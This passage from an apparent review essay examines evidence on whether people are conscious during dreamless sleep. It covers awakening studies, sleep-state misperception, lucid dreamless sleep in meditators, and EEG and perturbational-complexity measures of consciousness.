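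The preparation can't be the whole explanation, since people said no about half the time. We could estimate its effect by adding a decoy question. After a report of nothing, the researchers might ask some sleepers whether they had felt a sense of presence and others whether they had felt, say, a sense of wide open space. If nearly as many said yes to the decoy, we should be suspicious of the yes answers about presence. Asking for the depth rating before the follow-up would deal with the order problem.

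A second possibility is that the sense of presence arises during waking. When an alarm sounds, the person lies in the dark for an instant with nothing yet on their mind, much like Searle's example of background consciousness. When the question comes a moment later, they mistakenly place that instant before the alarm. This could account for both patterns if some people wake faster or more smoothly than others, since those people would feel that they had been sleeping lightly and would feel less sleepy.

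A third possibility is that people fill in a gap. *Mind-blanking*, a 2013 paper on moments when attention seems to be nowhere, mentions William James's idea that consciousness could feel continuous even if it had gaps, and raises the question of how anyone could remember nothing. If we don't notice gaps in consciousness, someone who wakes may assume they were aware all along and report awareness they don't remember.

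If the explanation from waking is right, people who wake equally fast should report presence about as often from every stage. Michalak and colleagues could not check this because they woke people only from N2, to avoid disrupting the other stages. Their estimate of a tenth therefore covers only N2, while defenders of the default view usually mean N3 when they talk about unconscious sleep. People may be unconscious much more often in N3, or they may forget more.

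### Why did so few people report nothing?

People reported no experience after about 36% of awakenings from N2 in both Wong's pooled database and Stucky's averages. Michalak's volunteers reported none after only 22%, even before the follow-up question. They also reported content less often, after 42% of awakenings, compared with 56% in the pooled database and 53% in Stucky's averages. White dreams account for the difference, making up 36% of the volunteers' reports but only 8% of the N2 reports in the database.

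So Michalak's volunteers may have had much the same experiences during sleep as other people but classified them differently. Like Siclari's volunteers, they had learned beforehand that a white dream is an acceptable answer. Stucky describes another team that first trained its participants in the questionnaire and cleared up any uncertainties, then collected many dream reports, even from N3.

The conditions in which the volunteers slept and woke don't seem to explain the gap. They slept in a laboratory for several nights and woke to an alarm, and Stucky found that people recall less content under each of these conditions. That fits the modest 42%, but we would also expect more reports of nothing. The time of night could matter more. In the 2013 serial-awakening study, Siclari and colleagues found that reports with content from N2 and N3 tended to come later in the night than reports of nothing,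 so a study that wakes people mainly early in the night should get more reports of nothing.

The earlier figures are also not all high. The 2026 study with sounds, lights and touches found 22% in N2, and *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis* (2020) found 19% among 20 participants. Figures that vary this much between laboratories can't directly measure how often sleepers are unconscious.

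The categories may also overlap. On average, about 70% of a person's white dreams were simple, with no impression of having forgotten anything rich, which would be roughly a quarter of all awakenings. Someone who says "there was something, but nothing much" may be describing a very similar state to someone who says "there was nothing, but I was there." Depending on where we draw the line, awareness without reportable content preceded between a tenth and a third of these awakenings.

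The share of awakenings reported as unconscious is therefore the share in which sleepers first report nothing, multiplied by the share of those in which they do not then agree that they had felt present. Both depend on instructions. If less well-prepared sleepers reported nothing 36% of the time and agreed in half of those cases that they had felt present, 18% of awakenings would be reported as unconscious instead of 11%. Nobody has tried this. Comparing people who had studied the manual with people who had never seen it would show how much the preparation matters, but not which group was right.

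### Feeling awake while asleep

Some people believe they were awake when recordings show they were asleep. *Sleep State Misperception in Insomnia* describes people who report sleeping very little or not at all after nights of normal or nearly normal sleep. Clinicians call this sleep-state misperception, or paradoxical insomnia.

Windt and colleagues proposed insomnia as a second place to look for experience in dreamless sleep. People with insomnia often pay close attention to whether they are falling asleep. If that attention also makes them more aware of what they experience while asleep, they may mistake those experiences for waking ones. Windt and colleagues think this could happen with thoughts, bodily sensations and realistic dreams, and that in some cases the sleeper may be in a state close to the witnessing that meditators describe.

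They support the last suggestion with two observations. People who misperceive their sleep show more high-frequency (gamma) brain activity, as experienced meditators do, and mindfulness training may improve sleep in people with insomnia. Neither observation is very specific, since gamma activity also accompanies attention and memory, and mindfulness might help simply by making people worry less about sleep.

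More recent studies have woken people and immediately asked whether they had just felt asleep or awake. Lecci, Cataldi and colleagues (2019), in *Feeling Awake during Sleep*, did this with nine patients with paradoxical insomnia and nine good sleepers. Good sleepers sometimes felt awake too, but the patients badly underestimated how long they had slept.

In *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder* (2025), researchers repeatedly woke people from recorded NREM sleep. Both healthy sleepers and patients with insomnia frequently said they had been awake, and the groups did not differ significantly. The patients' sleep also looked much like the healthy sleepers' on standard measures. Fast brain activity just before the awakening predicted the feeling of being awake, while standard measures of sleep did not.

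Not all of these should be counted as awareness without content. People were asked whether they felt awake, not whether anything was on their minds, and someone who had been thinking about tomorrow's meeting could reasonably say "awake". *The determinants of the subjective perception of sleep* reports 787 awakenings of 20 good sleepers and 10 people with severe misperception. The misperceivers felt awake more often, and their experiences were more thought-like. In both groups, the more dream-like the experience, the deeper the sleep felt. Good sleepers rated their sleep as lightest in the first two hours of NREM sleep, even though slow waves are most common then, and deepest in REM sleep.

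The people who felt awake may also have been partly right. Windt and colleagues note that one part of the brain can show wake-like activity while another is asleep. In some borderline cases, there may be no fact about whether the person was sleeping, so we could not call feeling awake a misperception. A simpler possibility is that people woke briefly and barely noticed, but *Dreaming and Insomnia* found no link between the number of short arousals in the last minute of REM sleep and whether people felt they had been awake. The researchers warn that a minute may have been too short.

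Windt and colleagues also mention microsleeps, lapses into sleep that can last less than a second and that many people flatly deny having had. Their denials fit bare awareness, but they fit James's suggestion at least as well, because someone who lost consciousness for half a second without noticing the gap would also insist they had been awake.

To identify awareness without content, researchers would have to ask people at the same awakening whether they had felt awake and whether anything had been on their mind. A person who felt awake and was thinking about work had contents. One who felt awake with nothing on their mind, but still had a sense of time passing, would be a much better candidate.

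### Were they just thinking?

Sleep thinking, or ordinary thought without a dream scene, is the strongest rival explanation for both kinds of report. A sleeper might have been idly going over a conversation and forgotten it when the alarm sounded. They would be left with an impression of light sleep and a feeling of having been aware, but nothing to describe.

Such thoughts are common enough for this to be plausible. *Chronic insomnia, REM sleep instability and emotional dysregulation* notes that thought-like experience is probably more common in N1 and N2. Of the 87 N2 dream reports long enough to analyse in the graph-analysis study, 14% described conceptual experiences with no visual imagery. In Michalak's study, thought-like experiences, like a sense of presence, were associated with sleep that felt shallower.

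Michalak's volunteers could report thoughts, however. They knew that thoughts counted as experience, so a remembered thought should have gone into the first category and a forgotten one into the white dreams. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the team counted a report as a white dream if the person had the impression of having *dreamt*. Someone who had been thinking in words might not have considered that dreaming, and might then have said "nothing" and agreed to a sense of presence.

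We could ask people who report presence whether they might have been thinking about something. If many then recalled a thought, the presence category would shrink. This question is as suggestive as the one about presence, so it would also need a decoy.

I think sleep thinking probably explains much of the feeling of being awake, since people who mistake their sleep for wakefulness describe more of it. It explains the presence reports less convincingly, because the sleepers who gave them had already declined two chances to mention a thought.

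### Blank minds in the daytime

Michalak and colleagues compare the sense of presence to mind blanking, in which awake people report that nothing was on their minds. The comparison is useful because researchers can watch what an awake person does during a blank.

Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, gave 62 healthy people a dull task. Digits or faces appeared about once a second, and the volunteers pressed a button for each one except the digit 3 or a smiling face. Every 40 to 70 seconds, the researchers interrupted them to ask whether they had been focused on the task, thinking of something else, or blank, or didn't remember. On average, people reported a blank at 16% of the interruptions. This includes "don't remember" answers, which the researchers counted as blanks because they made up only 2.6% of the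 total.

When people's minds wandered, they tended to respond quickly and to press the button when they shouldn't. Just before a blank, they were slower and missed more items. Early brain responses to the pictures, recorded at the scalp, looked alike in every condition, but a later response that some researchers take as a sign of conscious perception was missing before blanks. A computer program could identify from the recordings whether a person had just seen a face or a digit when that person was focused or mind-wandering, but not when they were blank.

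Munoz-Musat and colleagues conclude that a blank may be a genuine gap in the stream of conscious contents. This leaves the question about sleep open, because during such a gap a person could be conscious of nothing in particular, as Michalak's comparison implies, or have no experience at all. The volunteers still responded to more than 80% of the items just before a blank, so they were clearly awake, but people can press a button out of habit.

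Nobody in this study asked the volunteers whether they had felt present during a blank, though it would be easy to do. If nearly all of them said yes, a sleeper's no to the same question would seem to describe something quite different from a waking blank. If half said no, then either people often lose consciousness for a few seconds in the middle of a task, or a no is poor evidence of unconsciousness.

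## Can trained sleepers stay aware in sleep without dreaming?

Michalak's volunteers had to judge a moment that was already over. Someone who knew they were in dreamless sleep while it was happening would be able to give better evidence, and might even be able to tell researchers without waking up. Some contemplative traditions in India and Tibet teach that people can learn to stay aware during dreamless sleep.

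### Witnessing and the clear light

Advaita Vedānta and Yoga describe an awareness that continues in deep sleep, which English-speaking writers often call witnessing sleep. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, explain that the sleeper in this state perceives and thinks nothing, and does not distinguish an "I" from something the "I" is aware of. Sleepers can know the state only as they enter or leave it. If the Advaitins are right that everyone has this awareness every night, a practitioner learns to notice it rather than produce it.

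Teachers in some Tibetan Buddhist lineages describe a similar state, which they call clear light or luminosity. A skilled meditator may reach it just before a dream or during dreamless sleep. It contains no dreaming or thinking, and teachers say the meditator encounters the nature of the mind there. They count it among the highest states of awareness, so a student who reports it is also claiming an achievement.

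Some practitioners try to stay aware while falling asleep. Campillo-Ferrer, Alcaraz-Sánchez and Torres-Platas explain in *Exploring “lucid sleep” and altered states of consciousness* (2024) that in yoga nidra, people lie still on their backs, relax completely and try to remain aware of themselves between waking and sleep. Other practitioners become lucid in a dream, meaning they realise they are dreaming, and then make the dream dissolve.

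Thompson, Windt and others use the term "lucid dreamless sleep", adapted from "lucid dreaming", for cases in which people know they are asleep but are not dreaming. The term fits the traditional descriptions awkwardly, because knowing that one is asleep seems to be a thought, and they describe the clear light as having no thoughts in it.

### Asking people about the void

In a pilot study, five people who had recently been aware in sleep without dreaming described the experience in long interviews. All had some meditation experience and practised becoming lucid in their dreams. They spoke of a void, which three of them had entered when a lucid dream fell apart. Their descriptions covered the void itself (blackness, emptiness, sometimes light), their sense of themselves, their emotions, and their awareness. One felt located in the middle of nothing, while two said there had been no self. The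 three who mentioned emotions had enjoyed the experience. Nobody had recorded their sleep, and one was recalling an episode more than a month old.

To find out how common such reports are, the philosopher Alcaraz Sánchez ran an online survey for *Objectless sleep experiences* (2023). She recruited people through social media, a university's volunteer pool, and websites about lucid dreaming and yoga nidra. Of the 638 people who responded, she analysed the answers of 573. Her questions avoided terms such as "void" and "clear light". She then searched the written answers for three kinds of report: awareness that continued after a lucid dream dissolved, awareness of emptiness without a lucid dream before it, and simply knowing that one was asleep.

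She found at least one of these in the answers of 29 people, about 5%. One respondent described a space with "no colour at all, not even black or grey". Another compared the state to riding in the back of a very nice car on a smooth road with one's eyes closed. The 5% does not apply to people in general, because many respondents came from places where people discuss unusual sleep experiences.

About half of the 29 did not meditate, so Alcaraz Sánchez concludes that the experience is not exclusive to meditators. She found no statistically significant link with meditation, but the result was close (p = 0.062, against the usual threshold of 0.05). If we exclude people who reported only weaker, related experiences, 14 of 140 meditators (10%) gave one of the three sorts of report, compared with 15 of 311 non-meditators (5%). With so few cases, we can't tell from the survey whether meditation doubles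 the chances or makes no difference.

Lucid dreaming was more strongly linked to these reports. Of the 26 people with such reports who answered the question, 25 had had a lucid dream in the past month, compared with 60% of people without such reports. Part of this link comes from the definitions, because one kind of report was of awareness following a lucid dream, but only eight people gave that kind. Most of these lucid dreamers used no technique to induce lucidity, so many of them may not count as "trained".

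Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues interviewed 18 of the respondents by video and analysed the accounts of 12. Their method was meant to help people recall one particular episode rather than give opinions about such episodes. The interviewers asked how the experience had unfolded and tried not to suggest features the person hadn't mentioned. Each interviewee first practised on a trivial experience, spelling a word in their head.

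All 12 people described a phase that the team labelled "nothingness". One said, "there's an awareness. But there's nothing to be aware of." Four had entered it when a lucid dream dissolved, in one case after the dreamer jumped into the air. Five had entered it while falling asleep, and three found themselves in it.

When questioned further, however, the interviewees described things they had been aware of. Eight had no ordinary sense of a body but still identified with something, such as a sphere of light or the void itself. Five had sensations that resembled touch, sound or sight but were not quite any of them, such as tiny movements like television static. Seven mentioned emotions, mostly pleasant. The person who came closest to emptiness reported no self, vision or emotion, only a rhythmic tapping inside the chest, and decided only afterwards that the tapping had been their own.

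These results agree with what Woods, Windt and Carter found in expert texts about meditation, where supposedly contentless states also turned out to have contents. But a 90-minute interview could also add contents, since someone who is repeatedly asked how nothingness felt may supply an answer. The counts are also approximate. When two outside researchers sorted the descriptions into the team's categories, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

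The interviewees had slept at home without any recording, so it isn't certain that they were asleep.

### Signalling from inside sleep

The eyes keep moving in REM sleep, so a lucid dreamer can signal to an experimenter by looking left, right, left and right again, as agreed beforehand, while electrodes near the eyes record the movements. Stephen LaBerge and colleagues published evidence of such signalling in 1981.

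The method combines three kinds of evidence: brain and muscle recordings that show REM sleep when the signal arrives, eye movements that match the agreed pattern, and the dreamer's description on waking of how they became lucid and signalled. The recordings are needed because the person might otherwise have been awake, and the report is needed because ordinary rapid eye movements might happen to resemble the pattern.

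In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues asked lucid dreamers to signal what they saw while they were asleep. Most healthy volunteers sniffed in and out once if their eyes were open in the dream, twice if they were closed, three times if they saw nothing and four times if they saw something. The team recorded 150 signals from 11 people in REM sleep, including some that people with narcolepsy made by twitching facial muscles. In 23 of the signals, the dreamer reported seeing nothing.

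So people can report an absence while still asleep. But these dreamers had closed their eyes within a dream, where they might still have heard voices or felt the floor under their feet. It is much easier to report seeing nothing than to report experiencing nothing in particular.

### A nap with one dreamless episode

Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues tried to induce several kinds of lucid sleep in the laboratory. They recruited four people aged 19 to 38 who had all had a lucid dream and had some meditation experience. The volunteers slept two or three hours less than usual, avoided caffeine and arrived at seven in the morning. They listened to a 55-minute recording that taught them to attend to their breathing and bodily sensations, while the researchers flashed a light as a reminder to be lucid.

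After that, they had two and a half hours to sleep. If they became aware during sleep, they were to make the left-right-left-right signal, explore for about a minute and signal again. The researchers woke them after a signal or at the end of a REM period, questioned them at once, and later interviewed them for up to 90 minutes. A headband with two electrodes at the front of the head recorded brain activity, and other electrodes recorded chin muscle activity.

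Three of the four volunteers had five lucid episodes between them. The fourth reported only a second of near-lucidity, which the team did not count.

| Episode | Sleep stage | Evidence of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid dream that grew out of images at sleep onset | Non-REM, probably N2 | Sudden awakening and immediate report |
| Out-of-body-like experience | Unknown, because fluttering eyes spoiled the recording | Two eye signals |
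| Lucid dream | REM | Eye signal |
| Lucid dreamless sleep | Non-REM, probably N2 | A researcher's voice woke the sleeper |
| Lucid dream entered directly from waking | REM | Two eye signals |

The dreamless episode came from a 24-year-old who had taken part in two earlier trials of the method. The volunteer compared the state to floating in "a bucket of milk" and remembered having no thoughts, which was a pleasant surprise. The recording showed sleep spindles, short bursts of brain activity typical of N2 sleep, just before a researcher ended the state by saying the volunteer could now fall asleep. As the researcher spoke, muscle tone rose and eye movements returned, as they do when someone wakes up.

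The volunteer never signalled during this episode. The recording and the researcher's voice show when the volunteer woke up, but not that the volunteer was aware before then.

The report does not describe an empty state either. The volunteer felt each breath as a slow wave across the surface of the milk and heard the meditation instructions from a distance. Both are sensations, and the voice came from the real room. The volunteer also didn't know they were asleep. They said they had felt drowsy, as if about to drop off, and hadn't felt themselves wake up when the researcher spoke. Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues classify the episode as lucid dreamless sleep because it had no thoughts or hallucinations, but someone who believes they are awake is not lucid in the usual sense. The case looks at least as much like the sleep-state misperception of people with insomnia as it does like lucid sleep.

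The milk-like state may instead have begun earlier in the session, while the volunteer was awake and meditating. If they then lost consciousness for a few minutes without noticing, they might have remembered the drowsy state as lasting until they heard the researcher's voice. This would be hard to distinguish from continuous awareness in the interview.

The headband makes the sleep stage somewhat uncertain. It had no electrodes at the centre of the head, where spindles are strongest, so it is more likely to miss spindles than to show too many. Finding them is therefore reasonable evidence of N2. The absence of slow waves is weaker evidence, since the headband might have missed those too, and Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues accept that they may have confused N2 with a neighbouring stage.

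In the out-of-body-like episode, by contrast, the volunteer signalled twice, so they were clearly conscious and following instructions. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the volunteer was asleep, and they suggest the episode may have been self-hypnosis.

### The sleep of long-term meditators

If years of meditation made people aware in dreamless sleep, their brains might behave differently at night. In *Experienced Mindfulness Meditators Exhibit Higher Parietal-Occipital EEG Gamma Activity during NREM Sleep*, Ferrarelli, Smith and colleagues (2013) compared 26 long-term meditators, who had practised for almost 9,000 hours on average, with 26 people of the same age and sex who had never meditated. Each volunteer slept for a night in the laboratory wearing 256 electrodes.

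During NREM sleep, the meditators had about 35% more gamma activity (25 to 40 cycles per second) over the back of the head. Those with more daily practice tended to have more of it, while time spent on retreats made no difference. The result was clearer in N2 than in N3.

The difference in gamma activity does not show that the meditators were witnessing. Some people associate gamma activity with conscious experience, but, as with insomnia, it is not a specific sign of awareness. Practice could have changed the meditators' brains, and so their gamma activity, without any difference between the groups in what people experienced that night. Nobody woke the volunteers to ask what they were experiencing. Most of the meditators practised in the Theravada Buddhist tradition, mainly mindfulness and concentration, and the researchers did not select them for claiming to be aware in sleep.

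The meditators also slept 36 minutes less than the other group and spent 74 minutes awake after first falling asleep, compared with 44. Ferrarelli and colleagues found no correlation between gamma activity and either measure, and the meditators did not have more brief arousals, so broken sleep is not an obvious explanation for the difference in gamma activity. But people who sleep lightly, or whose brains already produce more gamma activity, might also be more inclined to take up meditation. The researchers chose to study sleep because they assumed that conscious effort and attention do not direct brain activity then, an assumption that would be wrong if the meditators had been witnessing their sleep.

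In 1990 and 1997, Mason and colleagues studied practitioners of Transcendental Meditation who claimed to remain aware of themselves in deep sleep while thinking and perceiving nothing. These studies are closer to the question because the claim is about sleep. But Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues object that such accounts tend to come from people with a particular set of beliefs. Comparing these practitioners with non-meditators also does not separate the effects of awareness from those of years of practice. It would be better to wake the same practitioner many times and compare the awakenings that followed this awareness with those that did not.

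### Can anyone signal from an empty state?

To signal from the void by looking left, right, left and right, a sleeper must recognise the state, remember the experimenter's request and intend to carry it out. Konkoly and colleagues emailed the task to their volunteers in advance, suggested practising it awake, and sometimes played reminders during sleep. Someone carrying out such a plan is thinking about something, so the signal would be good evidence that the sleeper was conscious but poor evidence that the experience had no content.

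Asking for two signals helps a little. The sleeper could signal on entering the void, stop thinking about the plan, and signal again a minute later. The intention could persist without thought, just as Crowther and Soteriou's dreamless sleeper still believes that the telephone will ring at 6.05 without thinking about it. But if it can persist without thought, it can also persist without consciousness. A sleeper who was unconscious for that minute and then remembered the plan would send the same two signals, so we would again have to rely on the sleeper's memory to tell whether they had been conscious in between.

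A similar problem affects the knowledge that one is asleep. Two of the people Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues interviewed said they had known they were in bed or sleeping but hadn't thought about it. People know many things this way, as a driver knows which country they are in. Such background knowledge would let someone be lucid without having a thought, but unconscious people have it too, so it cannot be what makes the state conscious.

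A signal from confirmed dreamless sleep would still count against the default view, unless its defenders count any thought in sleep as a dream. In that case, the evidence against the view would have to come from a sleeper who was aware with nothing in mind, and such a sleeper would not be signalling.

### What people expect to find

Many people who report these states have read about them. Most of the 12 participants whom Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues analysed already knew about the experience, either because they had had it or because they had learned about it. One realised while in the void that this was the kind of experience to discuss in the coming interview, and then gradually began to feel their body again. People with this prior knowledge may be describing what happened, or what they have learned such a state should be like.

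Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues had told their volunteers to expect unusual sensations such as vibrations and paralysis, partly for the volunteers' comfort and partly so that they would recognise such experiences. The researchers accept that this may have encouraged false memories.

Expectation does not easily explain all of these reports. Three of the four people whose lucid dreams dissolved had not intended that to happen, and one interviewee was somewhat disappointed to lose the scenery. The volunteer with the bucket of milk described the state without the grandeur of the traditional accounts and did not claim to have been asleep. But people can be surprised by an experience and still describe it in borrowed terms. Interviewing people who had never heard of the void would help, as long as the advertisement did not tell them what the researchers were looking for.

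### From trained sleepers to everyone else

A single well-documented case would not show how often dreamless sleep is conscious, or that ordinary sleepers who report nothing had the same awareness and missed it.

Training might reveal an awareness that was already present in dreamless sleep, as a music student learns to hear the bass line in a song they have known for years. Advaitins would expect this. Training might instead create a new state, or it might make sleep lighter and more like waking, so that trained sleepers are aware because they no longer sleep as other people do.

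To test whether training changes sleep or only helps people notice an awareness they already had, researchers could wake beginners repeatedly before and after a course, alongside a comparison group who spent the same time on something else. If the course only helped people notice, more of them should report awareness while their sleep recordings stayed much the same. If their recordings became more wake-like as the reports increased, the training probably changed their sleep. Ferrarelli's meditators spent longer awake and had more gamma activity, which fits a change in sleep, but they may have slept that way before they began meditating.

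Even unchanged recordings would not prove that the awareness had always been there, since the beginners would also have learned what to say. Reports from people without training are mixed. About half of the survey respondents who described such states did not meditate, so the experience doesn't seem to require long training. But the great majority of respondents described no such states, although many of them were lucid dreamers who paid close attention to their sleep.

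## Can brain recordings tell contentless sleep from unconscious sleep?

Researchers can't independently check waking reports against recordings of the sleeping brain, because they have to use those same reports to learn which brain activity goes with experience. Nearly every team has sorted the reports by whether the sleeper described an experience or at least believed there had been one.

### Comparing sleep with sleep

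A difference between recordings of a waking brain and a deeply sleeping one could have causes other than a change in consciousness. Someone awake keeps track of their surroundings and is ready to act. Their heart, breathing and muscles also work differently, as Lee, Baird and colleagues (2019) point out in *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep*.

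N2 sleep allows a fairer comparison, because people woken from it sometimes describe an experience and sometimes report nothing. Researchers can wake the same person from N2 many times and compare the recordings from the last seconds before each alarm. The sleeper has no task and perceives little of the room, so little of the recorded brain activity comes from perceiving things or performing a task.

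Even N2 has lighter and deeper stretches, though, and if people dream more in the lighter ones, a sign of light sleep can be mistaken for a sign of experience.

### Activity at the back of the brain

Siclari, Baird and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017). They recorded volunteers with 256 electrodes and sorted the reports into dreams, white dreams and no experience. One experiment used 233 awakenings of 32 people, and another used 815 awakenings of seven practised volunteers, most of whom had taken part in the 2013 serial-awakening study.

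In the last 20 seconds before the alarm, activity at 1 to 4 cycles per second was weaker before dreams than before reports of nothing. The difference was in a region at the back of the brain that includes most of the visual cortex and extends up into the parietal lobe. The team calls it the posterior hot zone. In the same region, white dreams also differed from reports of nothing, and so did dreams in REM sleep, although only ten people had given both kinds of report from REM sleep.

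Fast activity (20 to 50 cycles per second) was also higher before dreams, in the same region and beyond it. In the seven practised volunteers, some of this activity matched what they had dreamt. For example, when a REM dream included a face, fast activity was higher in an area that responds to faces in waking life. These differences were small and statistically weaker than the main result.

In a third experiment, a computer monitored brain activity at the back of the head in seven new volunteers during NREM sleep and woke them when slow and fast activity crossed a threshold. Excluding spoiled recordings, it was right in 33 of its 36 predictions of a dream and 21 of its 26 predictions of no experience. Overall, 87% of its predictions were correct, whereas guessing "dream" every time would have been correct 61% of the time.

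The computer chose moments when the activity was extreme. Slow activity in the region was about ten times as strong before it predicted no experience as before it predicted dreaming. The 87% accuracy therefore does not measure how well the method would work at a typical moment in the night.

### How slow waves might stop experience

The slow waves of NREM sleep appear when many cortical neurons fire together (the up-state) and then fall silent for a fraction of a second (the down-state). Physiologists call the tendency to drop from one state into the other bistability. Firing helps to bring on the silence because it triggers potassium currents that quieten the cell and briefly weakens the connections between neurons.

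*Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* compares communication between brain areas in wakefulness and NREM sleep, using recordings from inside the brains of people awaiting epilepsy surgery. While they were awake, an electrical pulse to one area set off a chain of responses in connected areas, all timed to the pulse. During NREM sleep, the same pulse often produced a slow wave and a down-state. Afterwards the neurons became as active as in wakefulness, but the timing of their activity was no longer related to the pulse.

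If experience requires distant parts of the cortex to keep influencing one another, slow waves could prevent it by making neurons fall silent briefly when a signal reaches them. The neurons would soon fire again, but the signal would go no further. That would explain why Siclari's volunteers could dream while slow waves continued in the front of the brain, as long as the back was free of them.

The explanation depends on the premise that experience needs this sort of communication. Tononi, whose theory of consciousness includes that premise, co-authored the 2017 study and the magnetic-pulse studies described below, so these results do not come from independent groups. According to at least one theory, a quiet cortex can support experience.

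### The Dream Catcher experiment

Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020) tested the spectral findings much more strictly in *The Dream Catcher experiment*. Siclari's team knew which reports went with which recordings when they analysed them. In the 2020 study, one team recorded sleepers in Finland and collected their reports. A separate team, which included Windt, had to work out which of 54 one-minute recordings came before dreams, without seeing the reports.

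The recordings came from nine people. For each person, three were made just before the person reported a dream and three just before the person reported experiencing nothing. The analysts tried five times to tell the two kinds apart, with a little more information each time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| What the analysts knew | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any recording | 29 of 54 |
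| Which recordings formed a pair (one dream, one not, same person) | 16 of 27 |
| Which recordings came from the same person | 16 of 27 |
| Which three recordings from a person had the same kind of report | 4 of 9 |
| The two complete sets of 27, but not which set was the dreams | 0 of 1 |

None of these results was significantly better than chance. On the first attempt, the analysts' program mostly grouped the recordings by person, which shows that the differences between people were much larger than any difference between dreaming and not dreaming. On the last attempt, the analysts applied the 2017 findings directly and chose the wrong set.

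That last answer is weak evidence. It was a single choice between two options, and the differences behind it were all under 0.4 standard deviations. With nine people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. It also used far fewer electrodes than the 2017 study and included only simple, static dreams from the first few hours of the night. It could therefore have failed to reproduce the 2017 result even if that result is correct.

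Wong and colleagues suggest another explanation, that slow activity simply reflects how deeply someone is sleeping. They had matched the dreaming and dreamless recordings for sleep stage and roughly for time asleep, so neither group came from much deeper sleep than the other. Siclari's computer, by contrast, woke people when slow activity was very weak or very strong, and researchers have long known that people report fewer dreams from deeper NREM sleep.

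I think this is a serious objection. But if slow waves stop experience, matching recordings for depth of sleep removes much of the difference the analysts were looking for. The 2017 finding was also local, which overall depth of sleep does not readily explain. A fair test would match sleepers on slow activity over the front of the head and compare them on slow activity over the back.

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objects that the 2017 study's no-experience group may include forgotten dreams, so the study could at best have found the activity that precedes *remembering* a dream. Part of the hot zone is involved in memory, and people with injuries there may stop reporting dreams. Ruby also lists 14 earlier studies with the same design whose results disagreed. For example, *EEG microstates of dreams* reports that successful recall from NREM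 sleep was associated with weaker 8 to 12 Hz activity over the temples in some studies, and with weaker slow activity over the front of the head in another.

Siclari's team thought the white dreams dealt with this kind of objection, since these sleepers remembered no content and still showed the posterior change. The comparison does rule out memory of a dream's content as the explanation. But these sleepers still remembered having dreamt, and the posterior change could reflect that memory.

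### Newer recordings

*Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (2024) found a similar pattern in people who act while partly asleep. In the 20 seconds before they began to move, slow activity at the back of the brain was weaker if they later described an experience than if they reported none. The researchers timed this window from the sleepers' own movements rather than from an alarm, but they still sorted the episodes by what people said afterwards.

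The pooled dream database from 2025 gives a better idea of how well recordings can predict what people report after an ordinary awakening. The database team trained programs on six of its data sets to distinguish recordings that preceded an experience from those that preceded a report of nothing, using three electrodes. Each program's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recording from before an experience above one from before a report of nothing, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best program scored 0.586 in NREM sleep and 0.700 in REM sleep.

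Both scores are better than chance, but 0.586 is far too low to tell whether a particular sleeper was conscious. Three electrodes may miss a local change at the back of the brain, so a denser array might do better. The team also found that an automatic sleep-scoring program rated NREM recordings from before an experience as slightly more like wakefulness. Either lighter sleep or a link between wake-like activity and experience could explain this result.

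Ping, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, call strong posterior slow activity "a robust marker for the absence of dream experience". But they also describe slow activity in REM sleep, including some below 2 cycles per second over the visual cortex, and strong slow activity in people having dream-like experiences while cut off from their surroundings. They suggest that some kinds of slow activity may mark this disconnection rather than unconsciousness.

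For simplicity, their guideline treats deep NREM sleep (N3) as a state without inner awareness. Yet in the pooled database, people described an experience after nearly half of the awakenings from N3. A doctor who used deep sleep as the standard for an unconscious brain would be using recordings from many people who were dreaming. Stucky cites a recent review that found no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming.

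### Measuring complexity

Other researchers have asked how varied the brain's response is when they disturb it. They use transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. Perturbational complexity turns the response into a single number:

1. The experimenters deliver the pulse many times while recording the EEG, and average the responses.
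2. They estimate the activity at many places in the cortex from the activity at the electrodes.
3. For each place and each moment after the pulse, they write 1 if the activity differs reliably from its level before the pulse, and 0 if it does not. This gives a grid of digits, with a row for each place and a column for each moment.
4. They join the digits into one long string and count how many distinct pieces it takes to build it. This is the Lempel-Ziv count, named after the computer scientists Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv.
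5. They divide by the count that a random string of the same length, with the same share of 1s, would be expected to have.

To compute the Lempel-Ziv count, we split the string into pieces from left to right. We keep adding digits to a piece for as long as it repeats a run that began earlier in the string. The first digit that breaks the repetition is the last digit of the piece.

The string 010101010101, for example, has a count of 3. The first 0 and the first 1 are each new, so each is a piece. The other ten digits repeat the pattern from the beginning, so they form a single piece.

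The string 011010001110 also has six 0s and six 1s. The first two pieces are again 0 and 1. The next digit, 1, has appeared before, but 10 has not, so 10 is the third piece. After that, 10 is a repeat but 100 is new, so 100 is the fourth. Then 011 repeats the start of the string but 0111 is new, so 0111 is the fifth. The leftover 0 also counts, which makes six pieces: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111 and 0.

The response to a pulse gets a low count if it dies out near the coil, which leaves the grid nearly all 0s, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way, which makes the rows copies of one another. The count is high only when the response spreads and different places respond differently. Darracq and colleagues describe responses that are rich and long-lasting in wakefulness, in REM sleep and under ketamine, and much simpler in deep NREM sleep.

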